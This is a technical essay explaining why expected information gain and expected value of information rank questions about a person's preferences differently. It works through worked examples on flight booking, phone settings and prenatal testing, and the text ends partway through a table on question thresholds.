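# Why value of information and information gain choose different questions about a person's preferences

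## Two ways to score a question about what someone wants

Preference elicitation means learning enough about what a person wants to make a good choice on their behalf. Travel sites do it when they propose flights, and clinical software does it when it helps a patient choose a test. People value different things, so the system usually starts out uncertain and has to ask. However, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) point out in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* that people find it hard to answer questions about the strength of their preferences, that many give inconsistent answers even after training, and that fatigue limits how many questions anyone will answer. The system therefore needs a way to decide which question is worth asking.

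Two scoring rules are in common use. Expected information gain (EIG) scores a question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. Expected value of information (EVOI) scores it by how much the answer should improve the choice that follows. The two can rank the same questions in opposite orders because an answer that reduces more uncertainty doesn't necessarily improve the choice more.

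### The set-up

A system must pick one option for a person from a fixed list. The person's *utility parameters* (θ) are the unknown numbers that describe how much that person values each feature or outcome. Given θ, every option x has a definite utility u(x; θ). *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest version, in which an option is a list of attribute values, each parameter is the weight the person puts on one attribute, and utility is the weighted sum.

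The system's *belief* (P) is its current probability distribution over the utility parameters. Chajewska and colleagues proposed learning an initial distribution from a population of similar people and then narrowing it for the individual.

A *question* (q) is anything the system asks about preferences, such as which of two options the person prefers, or whether a feature is worth more to them than some threshold. Each question has a set of possible answers (r). People make mistakes, so the system needs a response model, R(r | q, θ), which gives the probability that a person with parameters θ would give answer r. For instance, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) assigns each type of yes/no question a fixed rate of false yeses and false noes.

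When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$P_r(\theta) = \frac{R(r \mid q, \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(r \mid q)}, \qquad P(r \mid q) = \sum_{\theta} R(r \mid q, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The updated probability of each candidate value of θ is its previous probability multiplied by the chance that a person with that value would have given this answer, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For continuous parameters, integrals replace the sums.

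The system still has to choose under whatever uncertainty remains. The expected utility of an option is its utility averaged over the belief, and the *best option* (statisticians call it the Bayes act) is the one with the highest average:

$$EU(x; P) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,u(x; \theta), \qquad EU^*(P) = \max_x EU(x; P)$$

Averaging over a belief that mixes "this option is worth 1" with "this option is worth 0" makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing in both cases. A person's preferences alone do not fix such a common scale. Boutilier acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote and suggests that readers concerned about it treat utility as expected money or some other surrogate.

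### Expected information gain

*Shannon entropy* is the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,\log_2 P(\theta)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A belief that is certain of θ has an entropy of 0, a belief split evenly between two values has 1 bit, and one split evenly among eight values has 3. The EIG of a question is the average fall in this entropy:

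$$EIG(q; P) = H(P) - \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,H(P_r)$$

The average is over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of how to choose experiments, points out why an average is needed: a single answer can leave the system less certain than before. Suppose the system gives a 90% chance to one type of person and 10% to another, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. It asks a question that people answer correctly nine times in ten, and the answer points to the unlikely type. The two types are now equally likely, and the entropy has risen to 1 bit. But that answer had only an 18% chance of occurring, and the other would have left very little doubt, so the EIG is still positive, at about 0.21 bits.

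EIG can also be written as the uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes this form as the mutual information between answer and parameters. For a yes/no question that people answer without error, the second term is zero, so EIG equals the entropy of the answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the system assigns yes and no equal probability. Ranking such questions by EIG therefore means looking for the one that splits the system's belief in half.

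Neither form refers to the options the system will later choose between, so the system can compute EIG from the belief and the response model alone. *QUIVER* (2026), a system that questions a decision maker about trade-offs between competing objectives, represents its belief as a set of weighted sample points. It simulates answers to a candidate question and averages the resulting fall in the entropy of the weights.

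The rule comes from the statistics of experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took Shannon's measure from communication theory and applied it to designing experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An experimenter with that aim has no list of options, so the task requires a measure that works without one. But a recommender that uses this measure to choose questions also has to decide what to recommend.

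### Expected value of information

EVOI is the average rise in the expected utility of the best option:

$$EVOI(q; P) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,EU^*(P_r) \;-\; EU^*(P)$$

This formula averages over answers in the same way as the first, but it averages the utility of the best option. For each possible answer, the system updates its belief, averages every option's utility over that belief, and picks the option with the highest average. The score is the mean of those highest averages minus the expected utility of the option the system would have picked without asking. EVOI takes more computation because each candidate question requires a new search through the options for every possible answer. Vendrov and colleagues describe finding the best question this way as computationally impractical when a catalogue holds millions of items.

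Value of information comes from decision theory. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study at least to David Blackwell's work comparing experiments by how far they reduce expected loss. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, a reissue of their 1961 book), set out to make utility and subjective probability usable in the economics of sampling, which includes working out what a sample is worth before paying for it. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* gave the idea the name that later researchers used. In *Reflections on information and information value*, Sheridan (1995) compares Shannon's information, which is a reduction in uncertainty about an event, with Howard's information value, which is the difference between what one can gain by acting with knowledge of the event and without it. Chajewska and colleagues then applied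 Howard's measure to questions about a person's own utilities, treating what the person wants as the unknown event.

### One question, two scores

A small example shows both calculations. Option A is worth 1 to half of all users, the enthusiasts, and 0 to the rest. Option B is worth 0.6 to everyone. The system has this information but not the user's type.

Without asking anything, it expects 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, so B is the best option. Now suppose that one question reveals the user's type for certain. The entropy of the belief falls from 1 bit to 0 whichever answer comes back, so the EIG is 1 bit. An enthusiast will get A, worth 1, and anyone else will get B, worth 0.6:

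$$EVOI = 0.5(1) + 0.5(0.6) - 0.6 = 0.2$$

The whole 0.2 comes from the enthusiasts, who are half of the users. The answer moves them from B to A, a gain of 0.4. The others get B either way.

EVOI is measured in utility and EIG in bits, so multiplying every utility by 100, as if the choice were about a house instead of a sandwich, raises the EVOI to 20 but leaves the EIG at 1 bit. Huan and colleagues see this kind of stability as an advantage of EIG, since relabelling or rescaling the parameters cannot change the score. But EIG alone doesn't show when to stop asking questions. Boutilier considers a question worthwhile if its EVOI exceeds the utility the user loses by answering it, and the two can be compared because they share a unit. To apply the same test to EIG, someone must first decide how much utility a bit is worth.

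The two scores also differ when answers can be wrong. Suppose the question is "Are you an enthusiast?" and both types answer it correctly with the same probability. The scores fall as follows.

| Chance of a correct answer | Belief in "enthusiast" after a yes | EIG (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.278 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.119 | 0.05 |
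| 60% | 0.60 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Option A is better than B only when the system is more than 60% sure that the user is an enthusiast. That figure is a *switch point*, a value of the belief at which the best option changes. At 55% accuracy, a yes still gives the system some information, but it does not raise the belief above the switch point. The system would recommend B after either answer, so asking the question would not help the user.

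### When each score is zero

EIG is zero only if the answer is independent of the parameters, as in the bottom row of the table, where the user's answer is no more informative than a coin toss. This is because, as Huan and colleagues explain, EIG is also the average distance between the old belief and the new one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical. A question therefore has a positive EIG if at least one possible answer would shift the belief at all.

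EVOI is zero whenever one option stays best after every possible answer. To see why, imagine that the system asks the question and ignores the reply. It keeps its original choice, and averaged over all the replies that choice is worth exactly what it was worth before. A system that does listen can only improve on this, and it improves only by switching. EVOI is thus the average gain from switches, and where there are none it vanishes, however much the system has learned. If B were worth 1.1 to everyone, the perfectly accurate question would still have an EIG of 1 bit and its EVOI would be 0. The converse appears as a basic theorem in the lecture slides *Sequential Decisions*: when evidence is free and might change the decision, waiting for it is strictly better than deciding now. (The change has to be a real improvement, not a swap between two options that tie.)

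So a question with no EIG also has no EVOI, because an answer can't change the choice without changing the belief. A question can have EIG but no EVOI, though, if its answers would change the belief but not the choice.

The shapes of the two functions explain the difference. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) treats information as a spread of possible new beliefs whose average is the old one, and the value of the best option as a convex function of the belief, meaning one that never bends downwards. In the example, that function is flat at 0.6 until the probability of an enthusiast reaches 0.6, and from there it climbs in a straight line. Spreading beliefs out along a straight stretch gains nothing on average, so a question has value only if its answers land on both sides of the bend. Shannon entropy has no straight stretches. It curves everywhere, and any spread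 at all lowers its average. (DeGroot later generalised entropy so that one definition contains both rules; *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) recovers EIG as the value of a better forecast.)

When utility is a weighted sum, an option's expected utility depends only on the mean of the belief about the weights, while entropy depends on the belief's whole shape. An answer can therefore also remove a lot of entropy without affecting any recommendation, if it rules out both very high and very low values of a weight but leaves its mean unchanged.

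A zero EVOI means that a question would have no value if it were the last one the system asked. Boutilier warns that several questions may have value together even when each has none alone. He also argues that some parts of a utility function matter more to the decision than others. The utility of an outcome that cannot occur in the situation at hand is irrelevant. Even relevant utility information, he adds, may only marginally improve the decision, and a system can safely ignore it when the improvement isn't worth the effort of obtaining it. Usually, in his view, a system can find the optimal decision without fully knowing the person's preferences. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) starts from the same premise and uses EVOI to pick simple comparison questions in a configuration problem with 26 variables.

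## Booking a flight: attributes that do not differ and options that cannot win

A travel site has to book a user on one of two flights, one in the morning and one in the evening. From its experience with similar travellers, it gives an 80% chance that this user prefers the morning. A flight at the preferred time is worth 1 to the user and one at the other time is worth 0, so the morning flight has an expected utility of 0.8 and the evening flight 0.2. The user also has one of four tastes in meals, which the site considers equally likely and has no reason to link to a preferred time of day. Both flights serve the same meal.

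The user will answer truthfully, and the site can ask about either subject.

| Question | EIG (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Which time do you prefer? | 0.722 | 0.2 |
| Which kind of meal do you like? | 2 | 0 |

If the user says "morning", the site books the flight it would have booked anyway. If the user says "evening", which happens one time in five, the site switches from a flight worth 0 to a flight worth 1, so the EVOI is 0.2. The EIG of the time question is the entropy of an 80/20 split. The meals question has four equally likely answers and an EIG nearly three times as high, but the site books the morning flight whichever answer the user gives.

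The meal may still affect how much the user enjoys the trip. Suppose it adds 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 to the value of either flight, depending on the user's taste. The morning flight then has an expected utility of 1.1 before the site asks about the meal, and 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4 afterwards. Those four numbers average 1.1, so the site learns how good the trip will be but does not make it any better.

The time question has a low EIG because the site can already predict the answer fairly well, not just because it has two possible answers while the other question has four. A yes/no question that separates two of the tastes from the other two has an EIG of 1 bit, which is more than 0.722.

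How much harm this does depends on how many questions the user will answer. If the limit is one, a site that follows EIG asks about meals and books the right flight 80% of the time, while a site that follows EVOI always books the right one. With two questions, both sites book the right flight, though the EIG site wastes one question. But if the model also covers ten more tastes that don't affect the booking, each with four equally likely levels, the EIG site will ask about all of them before it asks about the time of day.

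The structure of a decision problem is sometimes enough to show that a question is worthless. An influence diagram draws this structure, using arrows to show what affects what. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, prove that a fact has no value if it is independent of the overall utility once the decision is fixed. This result does not cover taste in meals, because a user who likes the meal has a better trip. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, use a test that splits utility into parts and ignores any part the decision cannot influence. Enjoyment of the meal is the same on both flights, so the test ignores it, and taste in meals gives no information about the part that remains. *Agent Incentives* (2021) had already proved that, for a single decision like this one,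 such a test finds every worthless fact that the diagram alone can reveal. Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of problems with several decisions.

### A train that cannot win

Now add a train, which serves the same meal as the flights. The site assigns equal probability to the train being worth 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to the user. Asking the user which value is right has an EIG of 2 bits but an EVOI of 0, because even a train worth 0.3 is a worse choice than a morning flight with an expected utility of 0.8. A diagram without these numbers could not show that the EVOI is 0, because the train's value depends on the answer and the site could choose the train.

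The train is worth 0.15 on average, but its low average is not what makes the question worthless. If the top level were 0.95 instead of 0.3, the average would be about 0.31, still far behind 0.8. Yet one time in four the answer would reveal a train worth 0.95, and the site would switch:

$$EVOI = 0.25\,(0.95 - 0.8) = 0.0375$$

The EIG would still be 2 bits, because it depends on how likely the four levels are, not on what they are worth. An option with a lower expected value than the current best can be worth asking about if its highest possible value would make it the best option.

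*Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* covers two standard criteria that decision analysts use to rule out an option. One option dominates another if the known facts about the user's preferences imply that the user prefers the first. An option is *potentially optimal* if it is the best under at least one utility function that fits those facts. Neither flight dominates the original train, since a user who wants to travel in the evening may prefer a train worth 0.3 to a morning flight worth 0. But the train is not potentially optimal, because every user values one of the flights at 1.

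By that standard, the 0.95 train is not potentially optimal either, but the site should still ask about it. The site does not know which flight is worth 1 to this user, and a guaranteed 0.95 is better than an 80% chance of 1. Once the site knows the preferred time, it can book a flight worth 1, and the question about the train loses its value. Deleting every option that no user would rank first can therefore remove the best choice for a system that is still unsure of the user's preferences.

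A safer test is whether the option could be best under any belief the system might later hold. One of the flights has an expected utility of at least 0.5 whatever probability the site assigns to each preferred time, so the site can delete a train that never exceeds 0.3. A train that might be worth 0.6 should stay on the list, even though asking about it now has an EVOI of 0. Suppose users answered the time question correctly only 80% of the time and this user said "evening". The site would then assign both times equal probability, each flight would have an expected utility of 0.5, and a train worth 0.6 would be the best option.

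The two tests agree when utility is a weighted sum and the possible weights form a convex set, meaning that any average of possible weights is also possible. In that case an option that is best on average is also best for some possible user. The flight example does not meet this condition because the site allows only two types of user and no mixture of them.

### Adding a parameter and renaming one

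The meals question has an EIG of 2 bits only because the site's model includes a parameter for taste in meals. If a designer leaves that parameter out, the answer is independent of everything in the model, the EIG falls to 0, and both rules pick the time question. *BED-LLM* (2025), which uses EIG to choose questions for a language model to ask, gives a similar example. In a task about taste in films, a question about ice cream has an EIG of 0 even though its answer is unpredictable, because ice cream preference is unrelated to film preference. The EIG would be positive if the model also included parameters for taste in ice cream.

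Adding detail has a similar effect. If the designer divides tastes in meals into sixteen equally likely kinds instead of four, the EIG of the meals question rises from 2 bits to 4, although neither the user nor the flights have changed.

The EVOI scores are the same in all these versions. Let θ be the preferred time and ψ the taste in meals, independent of each other, and let the meal add the same amount c(ψ) to every option. After an answer r, the expected utility of the best option is

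$$EU^*(P_r) = \max_x E[v(x; \theta) \mid r] + E[c(\psi) \mid r]$$

where v is the part of utility that depends on the choice. The last term is the same for every x, so it cannot change which option is best. Averaged over the answers, it equals its value before the question, and the subtraction in the definition of EVOI removes it. A designer can add as many parameters of this kind as they like without changing the EVOI of any question about the time.

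Renaming the parameters changes neither score. If the site replaced "preferred time" and "taste in meals" with a single list of eight user profiles, the entropy of the belief would still be 2.722 bits, and the meals question would still remove 2 bits. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which also selects questions by EIG, computes it from the entropy of the answer and not of the parameters, so the parameters' names do not affect it. Changing the units of a continuous parameter, such as from euros to cents, changes the entropy of the belief by the same amount before and after the answer, so EIG is unaffected. EVOI also stays the same, as long as each profile keeps the utilities of the user it describes.

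One way to repair EIG is to measure information about only some of the parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) divides the unknowns into target parameters, which the learner wants to know, and *nuisance parameters*, which affect the data but are of no interest in themselves. The expected target information gain is the information an answer is expected to provide about the targets alone. With the preferred time as the target, the meals question scores 0 bits and the time question still scores 0.722 bits.

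This makes EIG match EVOI on meals, but someone first has to notice that the flights serve the same meal. It does not help with the train, because the train's value is a property of one of the options and so seems a natural target. The question about it would still yield 2 bits whether the top level was 0.3 or 0.95.

A parameter that doesn't affect which flight to book can still affect how the user answers a question. For example, the site might ask the user to choose between a morning flight with a hot meal and an evening flight without one, and treat the reply as evidence about time alone. A user who prefers the evening but wants the hot meal more will pick the morning flight, and the site will become more confident that the user prefers the morning. Sloman and colleagues call this *negative interference*. In their simplest example, each observation is a weighted sum of a target and a nuisance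 parameter, plus noise. A learner who expects the nuisance parameter to be small when it is large will attribute its effect to the target.

If the model is correct and has no nuisance parameters, data can be expected to move the belief towards the truth. Sloman and colleagues prove that nuisance parameters can cause the belief to move away from the truth, and that in extreme cases no finite amount of data is enough for the learner to recover. The problem was common in their simulations. They conclude that the learner faces a dilemma over whether to spend a limited number of questions on the targets or on the nuisance parameters. EVOI does not prevent the problem if it relies on the same mistaken assumptions about how people answer. The site can avoid it by comparing flights that serve the same meal, or by allowing for the effect of meals when it interprets the answer.

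### How elicitation methods leave parameters out

Methods for eliciting preferences have long skipped questions that cannot affect the choice. In the method of even swaps, a person compares options in a table and keeps simplifying it until one option is clearly best. *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* gives the example of a manager who must hire one of four candidates. She removes Diane, because Chris scores at least as well on every attribute. She then removes Bob, who is one point ahead of Alice on one attribute and behind her on the other three. The remaining candidates, Alice and Chris, have the same score for communication, so the manager stops considering it. Communication became irrelevant only after she removed the candidates who differed on it, so it helps to remove hopeless options before deciding which attributes to ask about.

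Strict dominance is rarely enough to shorten the list. If scores are random and independent, the chance that one given option beats another on all of five attributes is 1 in 32. Bhattacharjya and Kephart therefore have their system look for *probable dominance*, where it is at least 90% sure that the person prefers one option to another, and ask the person to confirm. In simulations with eight options and five attributes, the process took 14.4 steps on average when the system did not learn from earlier answers and 11.5 when it did. (Some of these steps were simplifications that the system made without asking anything.)

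Braziunas and Boutilier tested their EVOI method on a larger problem, renting a car, with 378 utility parameters and about 62 billion possible cars. They used a *generalized additive* (GAI) utility function, which is a sum of terms that can each cover a small group of attributes, where an additive function has one attribute per term. The groups can overlap. They compared their method with a strategy that asked about a random parameter, with the threshold set so that yes and no were about equally likely. Because the simulated users made no errors, each of these questions had an EIG of about 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. Ranking questions by EIG would therefore have given little reason to prefer any others.

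The EVOI strategy at least halved the loss in utility after 50 questions, while random questions reduced it by at most 20% after 100. This is strong evidence that it matters which parameters the questions are about, even when all the questions provide about the same amount of information. However, after 20 to 30 questions on average, no single question had any value left, and the program switched to random ones.

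A system can also drop irrelevant parameters without using probabilities. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) assumes that the system knows only upper and lower bounds on each parameter. The system recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the utility lost by not choosing the best option for the person. To choose a question, it compares the recommended option with the rival that would cause the most regret. A question about a parameter's bounds is scored by how wide the remaining range is and how differently the parameter counts in the two options. If the parameter counts equally in both, like taste in meals on the two flights, the question scores zero. In the car-rental problem, most of the strategies tested reduced the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions.

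Language-model assistants face the same task with a less clearly defined list of attributes. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, has the model estimate which attributes are relevant to a problem and then ask about the user's preferences on those. For an answer to a medical question, these might be empathy and technical jargon. Two users can share the same relevant attributes but weight them differently, so the model has to find out the weights too.

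### When the meal matters after all

The EVOI of the meals question depends on the details of the booking. In every row of this table its EIG is 2 bits.

| Situation | EVOI of the meals question |
|---|---|
| Both flights serve the same meal | 0 |
| A second morning flight serves a different meal | 0.05 |
| The site must also order one of four meals | 0.3 |
| Users with one of the tastes cannot face the meal in the morning | 0.025 |
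| Taste in meals is a weak clue to the preferred time | 0 |
| Taste in meals is a strong clue to the preferred time | 0.1 |

In the second row, the different meal makes the trip better by 0.2 for one taste and worse by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the other three. The new flight has an expected utility of 0.7, so the site would not book it without asking. But one user in four would gain 0.2 from the switch, so the question is worth 0.05. Whether an attribute is relevant therefore depends on both the attribute and the list of options.

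In the third row, the site makes a second decision, the choice of meal. The right meal adds 0.4 and a wrong one adds nothing, so a guess is worth 0.1 on average and an informed choice 0.4. The meals question is therefore worth 0.3, which is more than the time question, and both rules now pick it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* proves that, in general, adding a separate decision never makes any information less valuable if the utilities of the two decisions are added together.

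The fourth row keeps the original two flights and the same meal on both, but the meal and the time now interact. The meal is a heavy, spicy dish that lowers the value of a morning flight by 0.7 for users with one of the four tastes. For them the morning flight has an expected utility of 0.1 and the evening flight 0.2, so the site should switch to the evening flight. In a GAI model, meal and time would share a term, so the meal would no longer cancel out. Bhattacharjya and Kephart give a similar warning about even swaps. They assume an additive function and note that when the value of one attribute depends on another, no attribute is truly irrelevant.

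The last two rows add a correlation between meal taste and preferred time, which the example has so far ruled out. In the weak case, the chances of preferring the morning are 95%, 85%, 80% and 60% for the four tastes, which still average 80%. The meals question now provides about 0.07 bits of information about the preferred time, but the morning flight is the better choice for every taste, so the EVOI remains 0. In the strong case, the chances are 100%, 100%, 90% and 30%. The site books the evening flight for users with the last taste, which raises their expected utility from 0.3 to 0.7, so the EVOI is 0.1.

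A clue of this kind can never be worth more than the fact it is evidence for. Poh and Horvitz prove this for any fact that bears on utility only through another fact, and here the time question is worth more, at 0.2. They also subtract the burden of getting each piece of information, which can reverse the order. A site that has the user's meal preferences on file gets the 0.1 without asking. Asking about the time would then add only another 0.1, so the site should not ask if answering is more trouble to the user than that.

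Some methods depend on such correlations. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) model a population as several types of people and learn how the utility parameters vary together within each type. An answer about one outcome also shifts the estimates for others, so the system needs far fewer questions. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) sorts known utility functions into clusters and uses a few simple questions to decide which cluster a new user belongs to. In such systems, a question about a parameter that has no effect on the choice can be worth asking because it helps identify the user's type. The car-rental study excluded this possibility by treating its parameters as independent.

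Finally, the site's list of options may be incomplete. Boutilier's model and most calculations of EVOI assume a fixed set of choices, but in practice the list often grows. Keeney (2021), writing about business decisions, argues that framing a decision well brings out better alternatives than the ones people recognised at the start. If the second morning flight appears only after the site has finished its questions, the site will not be able to tell which users would prefer it. It can ask them then, as long as they are still there to answer. A site that had asked about meals at the outset would already have the answer. Such answers become more useful the less information a system has about the decisions it will have to make.

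## Prenatal testing: questions near the point where the best choice changes

The questions about meals and trains removed uncertainty that didn't affect the booking. EIG and EVOI can also rank questions differently when every question is relevant to something the system must decide, because a slight shift in the belief can change the choice while a large one may not.

Suppose a phone's set-up program must choose large or small text and silent or audible alerts for a new user. Each setting is worth 1 if it matches what the user wants and 0 if it doesn't. The program estimates a 51% chance that the user wants large text and an 80% chance that they want silent alerts, and the two preferences are independent. It can ask one indirect question, and each question it could ask has two equally likely answers.

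| Question | Belief before | Belief after | EIG (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do you use reading glasses? | 0.51 for large text | 0.61 or 0.41 | 0.029 | 0.09 |
| 2. Do you work in a shared office? | 0.80 for silent alerts | 0.99 or 0.61 | 0.199 | 0 |

After question 1, the program either picks large text, with a 61% chance of being right, or small text, with a 59% chance. That averages 60%, against 51% without asking. After question 2, it picks silent alerts whatever the user says. It will be right 99% of the time after one answer and 61% after the other, which averages 80%, the same as without asking. Question 2 therefore has no value, although its EIG is nearly seven times that of question 1.

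### Why small shifts can be worth so much

At a belief of exactly 0.5, the two versions of a setting tie. Suppose a question moves the belief to 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d with equal probability. The program then picks the version the answer favours and is right with probability 0.5 + d, so the EVOI is d.

The entropy of the belief is at its maximum of 1 bit when the belief is 0.5. A curve is level at its peak, so a small step to either side lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the step:

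$$EIG = 1 - H(0.5 + d) \approx \frac{2}{\ln 2}\,d^2 \approx 2.9\,d^2$$

Halving the shift therefore halves the EVOI but divides the EIG by four. Each bit corresponds to about 3.4 units of utility at a shift of 0.10, and to about 35 at a shift of 0.01. No fixed rate of utility per bit can convert EIG into EVOI, because the rate changes from one question to the next.

Away from 0.5, a shift is worth nothing until it reaches the switch point, and after that only the part beyond the switch point counts. For a belief p and two equally likely answers,

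$$EVOI = \max\left(0,\; d - |p - 0.5|\right)$$

| Belief before | Shift either way | EIG (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0 |

A shift of 0.10 yields more information at 0.80 than at 0.50, because the entropy curve bends more sharply towards its ends. At 0.80, a shift of d yields about 4.5 d² bits. So among shifts of the same size, EIG gives the highest rank to those that start from a fairly settled belief, which are the least likely to change the choice.

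From a belief of 0.80, no question with two equally likely answers has any value on its own. Even if one answer raised the belief to 1, the other would lower it only to 0.60, which would not change the choice. An answer must have a probability below 40% to change the choice from a belief of 0.80. The question about flight times was worth asking at the same starting belief because "evening" had a probability of only 20%, so that answer could lower the belief to 0. When one option is well ahead, a valuable question has a fairly unlikely answer that would change the choice.

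### The difference between two options

When there are only two options, a single quantity determines the value of a question. Let D be the expected utility of option A minus the expected utility of option B after the answer. Before the program asks, D is uncertain because the answer is. The best option after the answer is worth whatever B is worth, plus D if D is positive. B's expected utility averages out to what it was before the question, so it drops out of the subtraction:

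$$EVOI = E[\max(D, 0)] - \max(E[D], 0)$$

For question 1, let A be large text. D is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 after one answer and 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 after the other. The mean of max(D, 0) is 0.11 and the mean of D is 0.02, so the EVOI is their difference, 0.09. For question 2, D is 0.98 or 0.22. Because D is positive after either answer, the two means are equal and the EVOI is 0.

If A is ahead before the question, the formula reduces to the average amount by which B leads after the answer, counting zero when B doesn't lead. This equals the probability of a switch multiplied by the average gain from switching. A question can therefore change the choice often and still be worth little. Suppose the program must also choose between two ringtones. Half of all users value the first at 0.71 and the second at 0.70, and for the other half the values are swapped. A question that reveals which half the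 user belongs to has an EIG of 1 bit and changes the choice half the time. But each change gains only 0.01, so the EVOI is 0.005, far less than the 0.09 from asking about reading glasses.

Before the question, the two text sizes are nearly tied on average because the program can't tell which one this user wants and the wrong one is worth nothing, while the ringtones are nearly tied because nobody cares much which one they get. Looking for near-ties helps find good questions only if the options also differ a good deal in value for individual users.

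Raising the stakes of a decision increases D, and the EVOI in proportion, without changing the EIG. Suppose a third setting, whether to back up photos, is worth 10 when it matches the user's wishes. A question moves the probability that the user wants backups from 0.51 to either 0.53 or 0.49. The EIG is 0.001 bits, about one twenty-fifth of the figure for reading glasses. The EVOI is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, the highest of the three questions about settings.

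### A decision about prenatal tests

Chajewska and colleagues applied these ideas to a decision about prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can choose one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or no test. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate than amniocentesis and can be done earlier in the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, but chorionic villus sampling raises it more. After getting any result, the woman decides whether to continue the pregnancy. Each option here is a *strategy*, a full plan for which test to have, if any, and what to do after each possible result.

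The best strategy depends on the woman's age, which affects the chance of an abnormality, and on how she feels about the possible outcomes. Clinical practice had often relied on a single "universal" utility function, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best strategy in their model varied considerably with the woman's attitudes, especially towards miscarriage and having a child with Down's syndrome.

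An outcome in the model combines five attributes: the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she has a successful pregnancy later. These give 108 combinations, of which more than 70 can realistically occur. Each has its own utility parameter, a number between 0 and 1.

The usual way to measure such a number is the *standard gamble*. The interviewer asks the woman to imagine choosing between the outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst with probability 1 − s. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, so the lottery is worth s. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility to her is greater than s. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, an earlier study of the same decision, used the woman's own death as the worst outcome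 and a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy as the best.

An interviewer normally repeats the question about one outcome with different values of s until the woman's preference changes, and then moves to the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues ask each question only once, in the form "Is this outcome worth more than s?", and the next question can be about a different outcome. After every answer, the system updates its belief, works out the best strategy and estimates the expected regret of following it. If the expected regret is below a set limit, the system stops and recommends that strategy. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest EVOI.

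### Where to set the threshold

A threshold can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many questions about each outcome. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that the system needs to consider only a few of them, because the best threshold always lies at a point where two strategies tie.

To see why, take one outcome and let u be its utility. Assume, as the proposition does, that the woman's utilities for different outcomes are independent, so that learning about u doesn't change the system's estimates of the others. The expected utility of a strategy is then a straight line in u:

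$$EU(\text{strategy}; u) = p\,u + k$$

Here p is the probability that the strategy leads to this outcome, and k is the contribution of all the other outcomes at their average utilities.

Suppose the system asks whether u is above s, and would recommend strategy A after a "no" and strategy B after a "yes". The two lines cross at some value t, so A is better for women whose u is below t and B is better for women whose u is above it. If s is lower than t, the women between s and t answer "yes" and receive B, although A would suit them better. Raising the threshold to t moves them to A and changes nothing for anyone else, so the average result improves. If s is higher than t, the women between the two receive A when they should have B, and lowering the threshold to t corrects that. With the threshold at t, a third strategy may be better still after one of the answers, and switching to it can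 only add to the question's value.

The proposition makes the search manageable. A decision tree has an enormous number of strategies, but the paper also proves that the strategies that are best for some value of u never outnumber the tree's nodes. The number of thresholds the system must check grows in proportion to the number of these optimal strategies.

A simpler example gives the numbers. One strategy leads to an outcome whose utility u could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The alternative is worth 0.8 for certain. The uncertain outcome is worth 0.5 on average, so without asking the system recommends the alternative. If the woman says that u is above s, the average rises to (1 + s)/2, and the system switches if this exceeds 0.8. For thresholds of 0.6 or more,

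$$EVOI = (1 - s)\left(\frac{1 + s}{2} - 0.8\right)$$

| Threshold s | Chance of a "yes" | EIG (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.971 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.881 | 0.015 |
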